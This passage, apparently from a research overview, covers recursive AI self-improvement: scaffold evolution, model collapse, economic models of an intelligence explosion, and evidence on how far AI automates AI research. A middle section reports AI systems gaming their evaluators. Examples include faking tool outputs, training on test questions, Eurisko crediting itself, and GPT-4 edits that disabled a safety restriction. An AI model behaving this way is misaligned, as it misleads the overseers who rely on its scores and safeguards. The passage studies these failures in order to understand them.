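Other recent systems show that an improved scaffold can help many different models. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, an overview of work in 2026, describes a system called LIFE-HARNESS whose developers studied thousands of failed attempts by agents. Most failures came from mundane faults such as badly formatted commands and cluttered memory, and poor reasoning caused the fewest. The developers evolved a better scaffold around a small model, and it helped 17 other models without any retraining. A company called Poetiq evolved a scaffold that raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 78.6% to 90.9% on a set of hard programming problems. GPT-5.5 reached 93.9% with the same scaffold.

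These gains carry over because the faults they fix are common to many models. They are probably limited, though, because a scaffold has only so many faults to fix. Another system, HarnessX, improved results by 14.5% on average and helped most where the model was weakest. It was tested only on the tasks it had evolved on, so its gains might not carry over to other tasks.

A system called SIA got past a plateau on a task of classifying Chinese legal texts. Its score levelled off at 50% when it could change only its scaffold, but reached 70% when it could also retrain the model's weights. A plateau may therefore mean only that the system has used up one kind of change. It is weaker evidence of a limit when the system can make more kinds of change.

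Building a whole agent from scratch is harder than improving one. In the Meta-Agent Challenge, frontier models had a day to do it, and only 5 of 39 configurations beat a human engineer's baseline. The same instructions could produce a working agent on one run and a broken one on the next.

### Training on its own output

Retraining a model's weights on its own output can make it permanently lose knowledge, a danger that rewriting its scaffold does not bring.

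Suppose each document a model writes has a 1 in 1,000 chance of describing a rare disease, and the model writes 1,000 documents to train its successor. There is about a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease. If none does, the successor learns nothing about the disease from them and can't pass that information on to the next model. Over many generations, rare facts disappear, while any errors a model makes go into the next model's training data as if they were true.

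Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a language model on text, then trained each later model on the previous one's output, and the results got steadily worse. Keeping a tenth of the original data in each round greatly reduced the damage. The same year, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that the collapse did not happen when each generation's output was added to the original data instead of replacing it. In the example, every later model could then still learn from the original documents about the disease. So the danger is greatest when synthetic data replaces real data, no fresh data is added, and nobody filters out the errors.

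Real data keeps a model from getting worse, but the model needs something more to improve. Suppose it answers 60% of a set of problems correctly, then trains on the answers a checker accepts.

| Checker | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of training data that is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Good | 95% | 10% | 93% |
| Fooled by confident errors | 60% | 90% | 50% |

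Without a checker, the model can only learn to imitate itself. A good checker lets it train on those of its own answers that are better than its average, while a bad one makes the model worse. The useful information comes from the checker, which is why the method works so well in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers.

A sound outside checker prevents one cause of decline, but there are others. It can still pass a lucky guess that rests on bad reasoning, and it gives a model nothing to learn from when every attempt at a problem is wrong. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) also describes a study of models learning to program in which the training process itself was unstable. Success rates climbed and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero, although the tests were reliable throughout.

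### Who judges the improvement?

Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and sorted them in two ways. The first is by what the system improves:

- its behaviour while in use, including its scaffold (393 papers)
- its weights, through training (340)
- its evaluator (318)
- the process of AI research (139)

The remaining 60 papers cover theory, limits and safety. The papers can also be grouped by how closed the improvement loop is. A person may approve each change, an automatic signal may approve changes while people audit the results, or the system may run without any human review. Nearly all the papers describe improvement against a fixed, external evaluator, with people auditing the results.

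Chen and colleagues reserve "open-ended" for systems that also modify their own standard of improvement. They argue that the lack of a reliable evaluator holds such systems back. They rank evaluators from formal proof checkers, the most dependable, down to a model's opinion of its own work, and find the strongest self-improvement near the top. Research sits near the bottom because no test can show whether a line of research is worth pursuing. Researchers must both check whether a result is good and choose which questions deserve an answer, and a better checker would not help with that choice.

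The pattern fits the systems above, all of which optimized a number that a program could compute. But it may be partly an illusion, because researchers who want to publish a self-improving system have good reason to choose tasks with clear scores. Most of the papers are also less than a year old, and the survey couldn't include unpublished work inside the leading companies.

A fixed evaluator can leave a lot of room for improvement if it measures something like the cost of training a model to a given level, rather than performance on a fixed list of tests. Much of AI research consists of lowering such costs, so machines might improve a great deal without any judge of research quality. They would still need people to notice when the measure stopped tracking what mattered.

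The judge also has to be hard to exploit, because these loops keep whatever scores highest, even if it does so through a flaw in the test. One of Eurisko's rules gained a high worth by adding its own name to the list of creators of other rules' discoveries. A scoring error in an early version of STOP let a program reach an "accuracy" of over 1,000%. According to *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes faked the output of its tools, and agents in a test called PostTrainBench trained on the test questions or handed in models other people had already trained.

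Long searches make this more likely. When Zelikman and colleagues asked GPT-4 for 10,000 improvements to their program, 0.42% of them switched off a safety restriction, usually with a comment that this was more efficient. At that rate, a run of 700 experiments has about a 95% chance of including at least one such change. GPT-4 switched off the restriction more than twice as often as the less capable GPT-3.5, and the 2026 overview reports that stronger models exploit tests more often and more subtly.

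One response is to let the evaluator improve along with the system. Chen and colleagues describe the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which evolves agents and their evaluators together so that the test can get harder as the agents get better. Another method, Self-Trained Verification, trains a model to check its own work better. Chen and colleagues consider it an open question whether this approach solves the problem or only moves it, since something still has to evaluate the new evaluator. If an agent and its evaluator drift in the same direction, the scores will rise whether or not the agent is improving. To tell whether it is, people would need tests that neither the agent nor its evaluator has had access to.

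## When does one improvement make the next one come faster?

A machine can keep improving itself even if each improvement takes longer to find than the last. An intelligence explosion also requires each improvement to shorten the wait for the next one.

Under Chalmers's proportionality thesis, more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in design ability, so the gains never shrink from one generation to the next. But whether the thesis holds depends on how we measure intelligence, because gains that are proportionate on one scale may not be on another, such as the logarithm of the first. The thesis also covers only the size of each improvement, so showing that improvements come faster requires a further assumption about how long each one takes.

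In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky called the central issue "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much thinking power a system gains by using what it has to improve itself. He wanted each side of the debate to state its expected returns as a curve, so that historical data could rule some of them out. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad argued that the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion are scientifically implausible and that Chalmers had not overcome the case for scepticism.

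Economists have long studied how research effort turns into technological growth. In 2026, Cunningham and colleagues used curves from this research to work out when AI progress would speed up by itself.

### The elasticity condition

Their model starts with algorithmic efficiency, which doubles whenever the computing needed to train a model to a given level halves. That gives it a natural unit, unlike intelligence. Three effects then matter:

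- Higher efficiency raises ability, because a company can train a better model on the same chips.
- Higher ability raises the rate of discovery, because a better model is more help in finding further efficiency gains.
- Past discoveries affect new ones. They can provide tools and ideas, but they also use up the easy gains.

The strength of each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. To get the strength of a chain of effects, we multiply the elasticities along it. The total elasticity of discovery to efficiency is therefore:

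(effect of past discoveries on discovery) + (effect of ability on discovery) × (effect of efficiency on ability)

"Discovery" here means how much efficiency researchers add per year. If the total is above 1, progress accelerates even without growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs.

Suppose a 1% rise in efficiency directly raises researchers' yearly efficiency gains by 0.2%, and the better models it makes possible raise those gains by another 0.5%. Efficiency is then 1% higher but the yearly gains are only 0.7% higher, so the percentage growth rate has fallen. If better models instead raised the yearly gains by 1%, the total increase would be 1.2% and the growth rate would rise.

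In industries from farming to semiconductors, the effect of past discoveries alone is well below 1, which is why steady growth has required more and more research. Cunningham and colleagues report similar findings for software and AI algorithms. Any self-sustaining acceleration would therefore have to come from AI's help with research.

The table shows how much the total matters, assuming that it stays constant and that the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

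| Total elasticity | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 year | 1.41 years | 2 years | 75 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 1 year | 0.71 years | 0.5 years | 3.3 years |

At an elasticity of 1.5, the waits shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into about 3.4 years. No real machine can double its efficiency infinitely often, so the elasticity would have to fall before then. Still, the calculation shows that there might be little warning.

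At an elasticity of 0.5, each doubling takes about 41% longer than the one before, but efficiency never reaches a ceiling. An elasticity below 1 is evidence against an intelligence explosion, but not against open-ended self-improvement, which could continue ever more slowly. Progress can still be fast while companies keep adding staff and chips, as they have throughout the recent history of AI.

### How strong is the loop?

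To compare the condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it into a product:

return to research × response of research to ability × response of ability to efficiency > 1

The return to research is how many times efficiency doubles, in the long run, each time research effort doubles. This figure already accounts for discoveries getting harder. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, according to a 2024 estimate. Staff numbers at leading companies have grown by a factor of two to three each year, and computing for experiments by a factor of about three. If research effort has also tripled each year, the return is about 1.

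The elasticity of ability with respect to efficiency is about 6.5 in the model's units. Ability is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many test results into a single scale. Across AI systems, each doubling of training compute goes with about 4.5 more ECI points. This is equivalent to the 6.5 figure if doubling efficiency has the same effect on ability as doubling compute, as Cunningham and colleagues assume.

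With those two values, the product reaches 1 if each additional ECI point raises research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research about 15% more productive.

The actual figure seems to have been lower. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its first coding agent. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers. In a later survey about Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff reported working four times as fast with AI as without it, a fourfold uplift. If uplift went from none to fourfold over 16 points, it grew by about 9% per point. The strength of the loop is then 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or a little under 0.6. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, uplift would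 have had to rise roughly tenfold.

The 9% is the least reliable number in the calculation. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold uplift is very likely an overestimate, and research speeds up less than people's work does, because it also depends on computing. Both points suggest the true figure was below 9%. But 9% is an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful. If the first 8 points had brought no uplift and the last 8 had brought all of it, the recent gain would be about 19% per point, which is above the threshold.

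The return to research is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast efficiency grows, and choosing a different one can reverse the conclusion even if nothing else changes.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Return to research | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | The first stage of training, for the largest models | 0.8 | 0.5 |
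| 3 times | The first stage of training | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 10 times | All stages of model development | 2.1 | 1.2 |

Another method gives a much weaker loop. Cunningham and colleagues show that, under some simplifying assumptions, each ECI point raises research productivity by the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, multiplied by a number between 0.15 and 0.3. That number comes from a 2023 study of when a better model can replace more copies of a weaker one. Companies don't publish the spending share. If it were 10%, each point would raise research productivity by only 1.5–3%, giving a loop strength of 0.1–0.2. To reach the 15% threshold, companies would have to spend at least half their research budgets on running AI. The share may be rising quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that internal coding agents' share of its research compute had grown 100-fold in six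 months.

So the calibration is reasonable evidence that the loop was not far above 1 up to mid-2026, but it can't show how far below 1 the loop was, or whether the loop has crossed 1 since. Researchers at METR who worked on the calibration describe it as "very loose" and a first draft.

Better data would make this question much easier to answer. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish the training compute of models released since 2024, which would show how fast efficiency is growing. They also ask for a breakdown of research spending by staff, experiments, data and running AI, and for the share of technical advances that AI produced. The ideal experiment would randomly assign research teams different amounts of staff and computing power, then compare their progress. More cheaply, companies could ask managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice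 the computing power, or both.

### Better researchers or more of them?

A single measure of research effort treats enough weak researchers as equal to one strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that, by that measure, some number of first-year computing students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model avoids this by separating growth in the share of research tasks that AI can do at all from growth in how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing.

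For progress to accelerate, AI has to become cheaper to run and also able to do more research tasks. If it gets cheaper but the range of tasks it can do barely grows, the tasks left to humans limit the pace of research. If the range grows but AI gets no cheaper, the company has to spread the same number of AI researchers over more tasks. Each doubling of research effort must therefore more than double AI's output per unit of computing, and also more than double the research that would be possible if AI labour were unlimited.

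Tadepalli estimates the first return at 1.07. The computing needed for a given result has been falling by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while research staff have grown by a factor of about 2.4. The estimate for the second return is 3.45, and it relies on METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes half the time. Tadepalli combines the rise in this horizon with data on how long tasks take people to estimate how fast the work left to humans is shrinking.

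Both returns exceed 1, but the first only barely. Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values from the plausible ranges, and both conditions held in 49% of them. The ranges reflect disagreements between published estimates, so this figure is not the probability of an explosion. The draws are more useful for showing that what we most need to know is how fast AI is getting cheaper to run. Acceleration occurred in none of the draws where this rate was in the slowest fifth of its values, and in 85% of those where it was in the fastest fifth.

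The second return may be too high because Tadepalli assumes that an AI system can do every task up to a certain length and none above it. Choosing a promising research direction might take an expert an hour, but an agent that can write software for days might still do it badly.

Tadepalli's 1.07 is compatible with the loop strength of 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strongly research has responded to better AI so far, while Tadepalli calculates what would eventually happen if present trends continued until AI did nearly all of the research. Progress could be slowing by the first measure and still be on course to accelerate by the second.

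### Is full automation enough?

Full automation of AI research would strengthen the loop, because doubling the efficiency of AI researchers would double the research workforce. But it would lead to an explosion, with each doubling coming faster than the last, only if the return to research is above 1. At a return of exactly 1, each doubling of the workforce brings just enough progress to double it again in the same amount of time.

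In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated the return at between 1 and 4, and argued that it is probably high enough for a software-driven explosion to be plausible after full automation. In a follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden also modelled the initial jump in speed from automation and the distance to the limits of software. Tadepalli compares estimates of the return from several fields, including two by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

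| Evidence | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computing needed to run AI (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but all the ranges except the last extend below 1. Suppose that doubling research effort also doubles the pace of discovery. With the chess figure, each doubling of efficiency at a fully automated laboratory would take about 15% longer than the one before, while with the language-model figure it would take about 28% less time. If the true value is below 1, a company that replaced every researcher with machines could get a large one-off jump in speed and then slow down.

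Acceleration also doesn't require full automation. In Tadepalli's model, people always keep some share of the tasks, yet progress accelerates if that share shrinks fast enough. The condition that Cunningham and colleagues derive doesn't include full automation either. An outsider who waited for full automation before looking for acceleration could miss years of it.

### Bottlenecks

All these estimates could be too optimistic if research runs short of something AI can't supply. Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one can readily make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it can't.

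AI researchers need chips to run experiments to test their ideas. If each researcher needs ten experiments a week and the chips allow a thousand, a 101st researcher adds nothing. But many clever researchers might choose their experiments better, design them more carefully or learn more from small ones.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested how well computing can substitute for employees, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period, and the companies bought much more of it per employee, as they would if the two were good substitutes. A 1% rise in salaries relative to the price of computing went with a 2.6% rise in computing per employee, which makes the two strong substitutes.

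But the leading models also grew, so a realistic experiment needed more computing power. Whitfill and Wu ran a second analysis that counted how many experiments near the size of the leading models each company could afford. The estimate fell to about –0.1, statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for inputs that can't replace each other at all. If that is right, AI researchers alone could not sustain an acceleration, however many there were.

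The data can't show which analysis is better, partly because there are only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu also lacked yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Eth and Davidson's case for an explosion holds if the first analysis is right, but probably fails if the second is.

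**Human judgement.** If AI never learned to judge which ideas were worth pursuing, research could become far faster and then stop accelerating, because people would still have to do that part. Suppose AI can do half of all research tasks and every task is indispensable. Even unlimited AI labour could then only double research output, because the same people can spend at most twice as much time on their half. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is ten times. These limits rise to about 6 times and 370 times if doing more of one task can partly make up for doing less of another, to the degree Tadepalli assumes.

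The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress is progress in data. Better filtering of web text, for example, gives a boost that can't be repeated indefinitely. If that is right, faster algorithm research would bring less progress than the models predict. But Cunningham and colleagues note that companies may be able to automate the production of data for the later stages of training, including the practice problems used in reinforcement learning. They also cite a 2024 analysis that found most algorithmic progress lets models get more out of the same data, which would make a data shortage less serious.

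Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that many algorithmic improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. A company that couldn't add chips might therefore get little from better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which ability equals compute multiplied by the smaller of efficiency and compute. If compute is stuck at 10, ability rises with efficiency until efficiency reaches 10, then stays at 100 however much efficiency improves.

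This evidence comes from a period when companies were rapidly adding chips, so they had good reason to look for improvements that worked at large scale. If the supply of chips were fixed, they would have reason to look for improvements that work at small scale, as university laboratories already do. We don't know whether they would find enough.

A shortage of chips may also ease, because better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that such economic loops add to the strength of the research loop, so the two together could produce an acceleration that neither could produce alone. This kind of acceleration would probably be slower, because building data centres and chip factories takes longer than changing software.

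The METR researchers do not find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Growth spurts and narrow acceleration

The elasticity can rise above 1 for a while and then fall back. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts because AI will be better at improving some parts of model training than others.

Suppose training has two necessary stages that each cost $50 million, and AI halves the cost of the second stage every year but can't improve the first. The total cost falls from $100 million to $75 million, then to $62.5 million and $56.3 million, but it can never fall below the $50 million cost of the first stage. Each halving of the second stage's cost takes less off the total than the one before.

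Some parts also have little room for improvement. If a piece of code already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed, research can at most double the code's speed on that chip. AlphaEvolve's savings on Gemini's training came from code of this kind. A network's design may have much more room for improvement, but changes to it are harder to test, so AI may help with them less.

In a METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe, agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress had roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. People who worked on the same problem estimated that each further 1% improvement cost about $2,500 of human labour, and their returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' result comes from a single run, but it suggests that running current agents for longer would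 not by itself sustain self-improvement.

Acceleration could also be narrow, because the loop only needs AI to get better at finding efficiency gains. A company's models might improve faster and faster at optimising training code, where a program can check every result, while their ability to run a business or treat patients improved at the old pace. Rising scores on tests of AI research would then be a poor guide to the effect on the wider economy.

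The two might not stay separate for long. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built to optimise test scores could discover, for example, a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything.

### The recursive reproduction number

Epidemiologists describe an epidemic by its reproduction number, the average number of people each patient infects. The epidemic grows if the number is above 1 and shrinks if it is below. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, proposes a similar number for AI research:

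R = χa / σ

Here *a* is how strongly a gain in AI's research ability would raise later research productivity if none of the benefit were lost. χ is the fraction of the benefit that survives testing, training and integration into the next model, and σ measures how quickly research gets harder. If *a* is 2, χ is 0.5 and σ is 1.25, then R is 0.8, so each gain leads to a smaller one and the effect dies away.

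This threshold is nearly the same as the elasticity condition, so the loop strength of 0.6 can serve as a first guess at R. The main difference is that Burtsev includes the delay before an improvement reaches the next model. If R is 1.5 and the delay is six months, a gain can grow at most 1.5-fold every six months, or 2.25-fold a year. Adding staff or chips raises that limit only if it shortens the delay or raises R.

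Burtsev also distinguishes how fast progress is from how much it drives further progress. A company with enormous resources can advance quickly even when R is well below 1. When R is only just above 1, gains multiply slowly, so a company's progress can still look ordinary. How fast test scores rise is therefore weak evidence of whether R has passed 1.

To see how much R matters, Burtsev simulated progress towards fixed levels of ability labelled AGI and superintelligence. Research gets harder without limit as ability approaches a ceiling, so R always eventually falls below 1.

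| Strength of feedback (*a*) | Years to AGI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

In the second row, R never reaches 1, yet feedback brings superintelligence 22 years closer. In the third, R rises only modestly above 1 and falls below it again before AGI, but feedback almost halves the wait for AGI. Burtsev chose the 24 years to match surveys of experts and picked the feedback strengths to show a range of outcomes, since nobody has measured *a*, χ or σ directly, so the dates are not forecasts.

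R can also describe several companies at once. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.7, so neither could sustain an acceleration alone. If each also gains 0.4 from the other's advances, through published papers, shared software or staff who change jobs, the combined R is 1.1. Measurements inside one company could miss this acceleration.

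## Which parts of AI research can machines do today?

Every research task that machines can't do limits how much they can speed up research as a whole. To find that limit, we need to know what the tasks are, but the usual job descriptions are too vague to help.

### A task list for AI research

Economists who study automation usually break jobs into tasks. Their standard source is O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 jobs in the American economy. The job closest to AI researcher is described in terms as broad as solving problems with hardware and software, which could cover almost anything an AI engineer does.

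Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a finer list for AI research alone. It takes the six phases that OpenAI borrowed for its September report, which run from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings, and divides them into more than sixty tasks. Epoch AI's researchers split a task whenever they thought machines might take over its parts at very different times. They were especially careful to separate decisions that need "taste", such as whether to scale up a training recipe, because people disagree about these. They also rated how far current AI automates each task.

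| Rating | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful | Everything |
| 1 | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | The work, much as before |
| 2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive the work and review everything |
| 3 | Large chunks, under close direction | Make the decisions and join the pieces together |
| 4 | Most of the task, from a broad request | Supervise, correct and approve |
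| 5 | The whole task | Little or nothing |

The list is meant to stop forecasters from relying on whatever is easiest to measure. When a test score rises, they can look up which parts of AI research the test covers. Companies could also use the list to sort records of what their agents do, or to ask staff how much AI helps with each task.

Epoch AI calls its ratings subjective, and a simple count of automated tasks could mislead even if every rating were right. If machines did 57 of 60 tasks, the other three might still take up most of a researcher's week. Some tasks, such as writing memos, might never be automated because machines may not need to do them. Epoch AI also points out that machines might improve AI in ways that differ from human research and that a list of human tasks would miss.

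### OpenAI's research intern

The most detailed figures on real research work come from two reports that OpenAI published in September and November 2026. OpenAI says that in September it reached its goal of an automated "research intern". By this it means a system that does clearly specified pieces of research while people direct it, some of which would keep a skilled researcher busy for a few days. People still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

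The definition doesn't set a minimum success rate for the intern. A system that finished one such task in five might qualify, although few people would accept that rate from a human intern.

OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily. The September report covers use up to mid-August. OpenAI updated the figures on 18 November, and the main results appear in two news articles, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026).

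| Measure | September report | November report |
|---|---|---|
| Daily agent use by the median researcher | over $600 | $2,400 |
| Daily agent use by a researcher at the 90th percentile | over $7,000 | $23,000 |
| Eight-hour days of agent work per researcher per day | 3.1 | 5.7 |

The dollar figures are what outside customers would pay for the same use, not what it costs OpenAI. They can rise because researchers do more with agents, because researchers switch to more expensive models, or because the models behave differently. The last row is also a poor measure of achievement, since an agent that spends all night on a hopeless approach adds more than a full day to the total. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* says the 3.1 figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

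Success rates are more informative, but they depend on who decides what counts as success. For the September report, OpenAI grouped tasks by how long they would take a person and used an AI classifier to judge the results. It included only tasks whose outcome it could find and left out those with uncertain verdicts. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the last six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a person to step in at least once.

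Leaving out unclear cases could overstate the agents' success rate. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks and succeed at 36 of the 60 that have a clear outcome. The measured success rate is 60%. If they succeed at only 8 of the other 40, the true rate is 44%. Agents may well do worse on the unclear tasks, because they are best at work with a clear outcome.

The November report used an updated method and counted a task as a success only if agents finished it without help. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The success rate also varied by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve finished models.

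OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents, so the rise may not come only from better agents. The effect could be large. Suppose a team gives agents only two kinds of task, and they always succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of tasks involving serving code. If monitoring makes up a fifth of the tasks, the overall success rate is 36%. If it grows to three fifths, the rate rises to 57%, even though the agents haven't improved.

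Comparing tasks of similar length removes some of this effect, but two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. The bias could also understate the agents' progress, because OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level work. OpenAI could separate improvement in the agents from changes in the tasks by giving March's and October's agents the same set of tasks.

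The company also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its computing power. If a team's output is proportional to its size, someone willing to give up 40% of the staff thinks six people with agents are worth at least ten without them. But the question was hypothetical, so nobody actually had to give up staff or computing power.

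In interviews, the same researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and said the agents produced "AI slop", meaning large amounts of careless work.

### Shadow evaluations

OpenAI's figures cover tasks that take hours and whose purpose people had already decided, but a research project takes months. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether an agent could handle a whole project. In what they call a shadow evaluation, an agent takes on the central question of a paper that isn't yet public, and the paper's authors grade its work as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

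Kirgis and colleagues used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about building a detector that warns when TabPFN, a model for tables of data, is given data unlike what it was built to handle. The authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credits for running experiments, and full access to the web. It could also send drafts to several AI reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues stepped in to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day, and ask for clearer writing.

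| Criterion | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

Both papers ran over the nine-page limit, so they would have been rejected even without a review. The graders did find some minor results interesting. One was that training a model to adopt only the style of harmful answers did not make it misbehave more widely.

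Both agents stopped exploring too early. The one working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but chose a method after five. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, after small tests that could not have shown whether those aims were feasible, and neither fundamentally changed its approach. Each spent less than half of its $3,000 budget.

Two papers are a very small sample, since an agent that wrote acceptable papers half the time would still fail both tests one time in four. But neither paper came close to acceptance, which is stronger evidence than the number of failures. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated one of the projects with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures.

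The graders knew that a machine had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kapoor and two of the other authors also wrote *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which argues that people and organisations will determine how quickly AI has its effects, so they were not neutral about the result. However, they released the reviews, and the logs for the paper that has since become public, so that other experts can judge the work.

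A more serious limit is that companies may not need papers like these. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the leading companies' progress depends on open-ended research rather than on steadily improving a well-defined measure.

The models that Kirgis and colleagues tested are also out of date. Their results were published in August 2026, before the release of the strongest public models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. They planned further tests with newer models. According to Epoch AI's publications page, *Our latest work*, the group tested both of these and four other models on 17 November, using real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee. So the weakness has probably not disappeared, though Epoch AI's work differs from designing new AI methods.

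### From choosing a problem to scaling up a result

Together, the two kinds of evidence give a rough picture of each part of the work.

There is little evidence on whether machines can choose research problems, because people rarely let them. OpenAI reported in September that high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text its agents produced. In the shadow evaluations, people supplied the questions. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study co-written by OpenAI staff, analysed how 1,819 academic scientists from seven fields used ChatGPT. The scientists often asked it to propose broad research directions, but when developing a specific question, they usually supplied it themselves and asked the model to refine or evaluate it.

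Machines can contribute more to research ideas than is commonly assumed. Both graders in the shadow evaluations said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches, and originality was the personas paper's highest score. The evidence from OpenAI is changing quickly. According to The Rundown AI, researchers interviewed for the November report said people came up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for the first stage of training GPT-6.2 Astra. "Helped" could mean anything from a small contribution to a large one. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

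Agents are good at writing research code. In the shadow evaluations they did all the engineering themselves, apart from the one software bug, although 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. The 25% success rate for serving code shows that they are not good at every kind of programming. One likely reason is that serving code has to fit into a large existing system and run fast on particular hardware, while an agent starting its own project can choose tools it knows.

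Agents also help people debug code. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had failed. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team ended its office hours.

Running and watching experiments is the most automated part. The success rate at OpenAI was 79%, and one of the shadow agents rented four machines that kept crashing, traced the fault to a missing system folder and fixed it. This work is easier to automate because it soon becomes clear whether a run has recovered. But with a 21% failure rate, a company would still want a person to monitor its most expensive training runs.

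Agents are much less reliable at interpreting results. The TabPFN agent tried six signals from inside the model, found that none gave an advantage, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this a "'proof by example' fallacy". The agent did find a statistical error in a result that seemed to overturn its conclusion.

Humans at OpenAI still decide what to scale up. The personas agent faced a small version of this decision and chose badly. It repeated its main negative finding on larger and larger models before comparing its method with a rival one, and that comparison overturned the finding. At a leading company, the same mistake could waste a full-scale training run.

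### How research benchmarks work

Researchers have tried to measure these skills with benchmarks since well before companies published figures on their own agents. Three were especially influential:

- **MLE-bench** uses 75 past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the best predictions from a set of data. The agent trains a model, and its predictions get a score that can be compared with those of the human contestants.
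- **RE-Bench**, from METR, has seven research engineering problems, such as making a piece of chip code faster. METR had 61 experts make 71 attempts under the same conditions as the agents.
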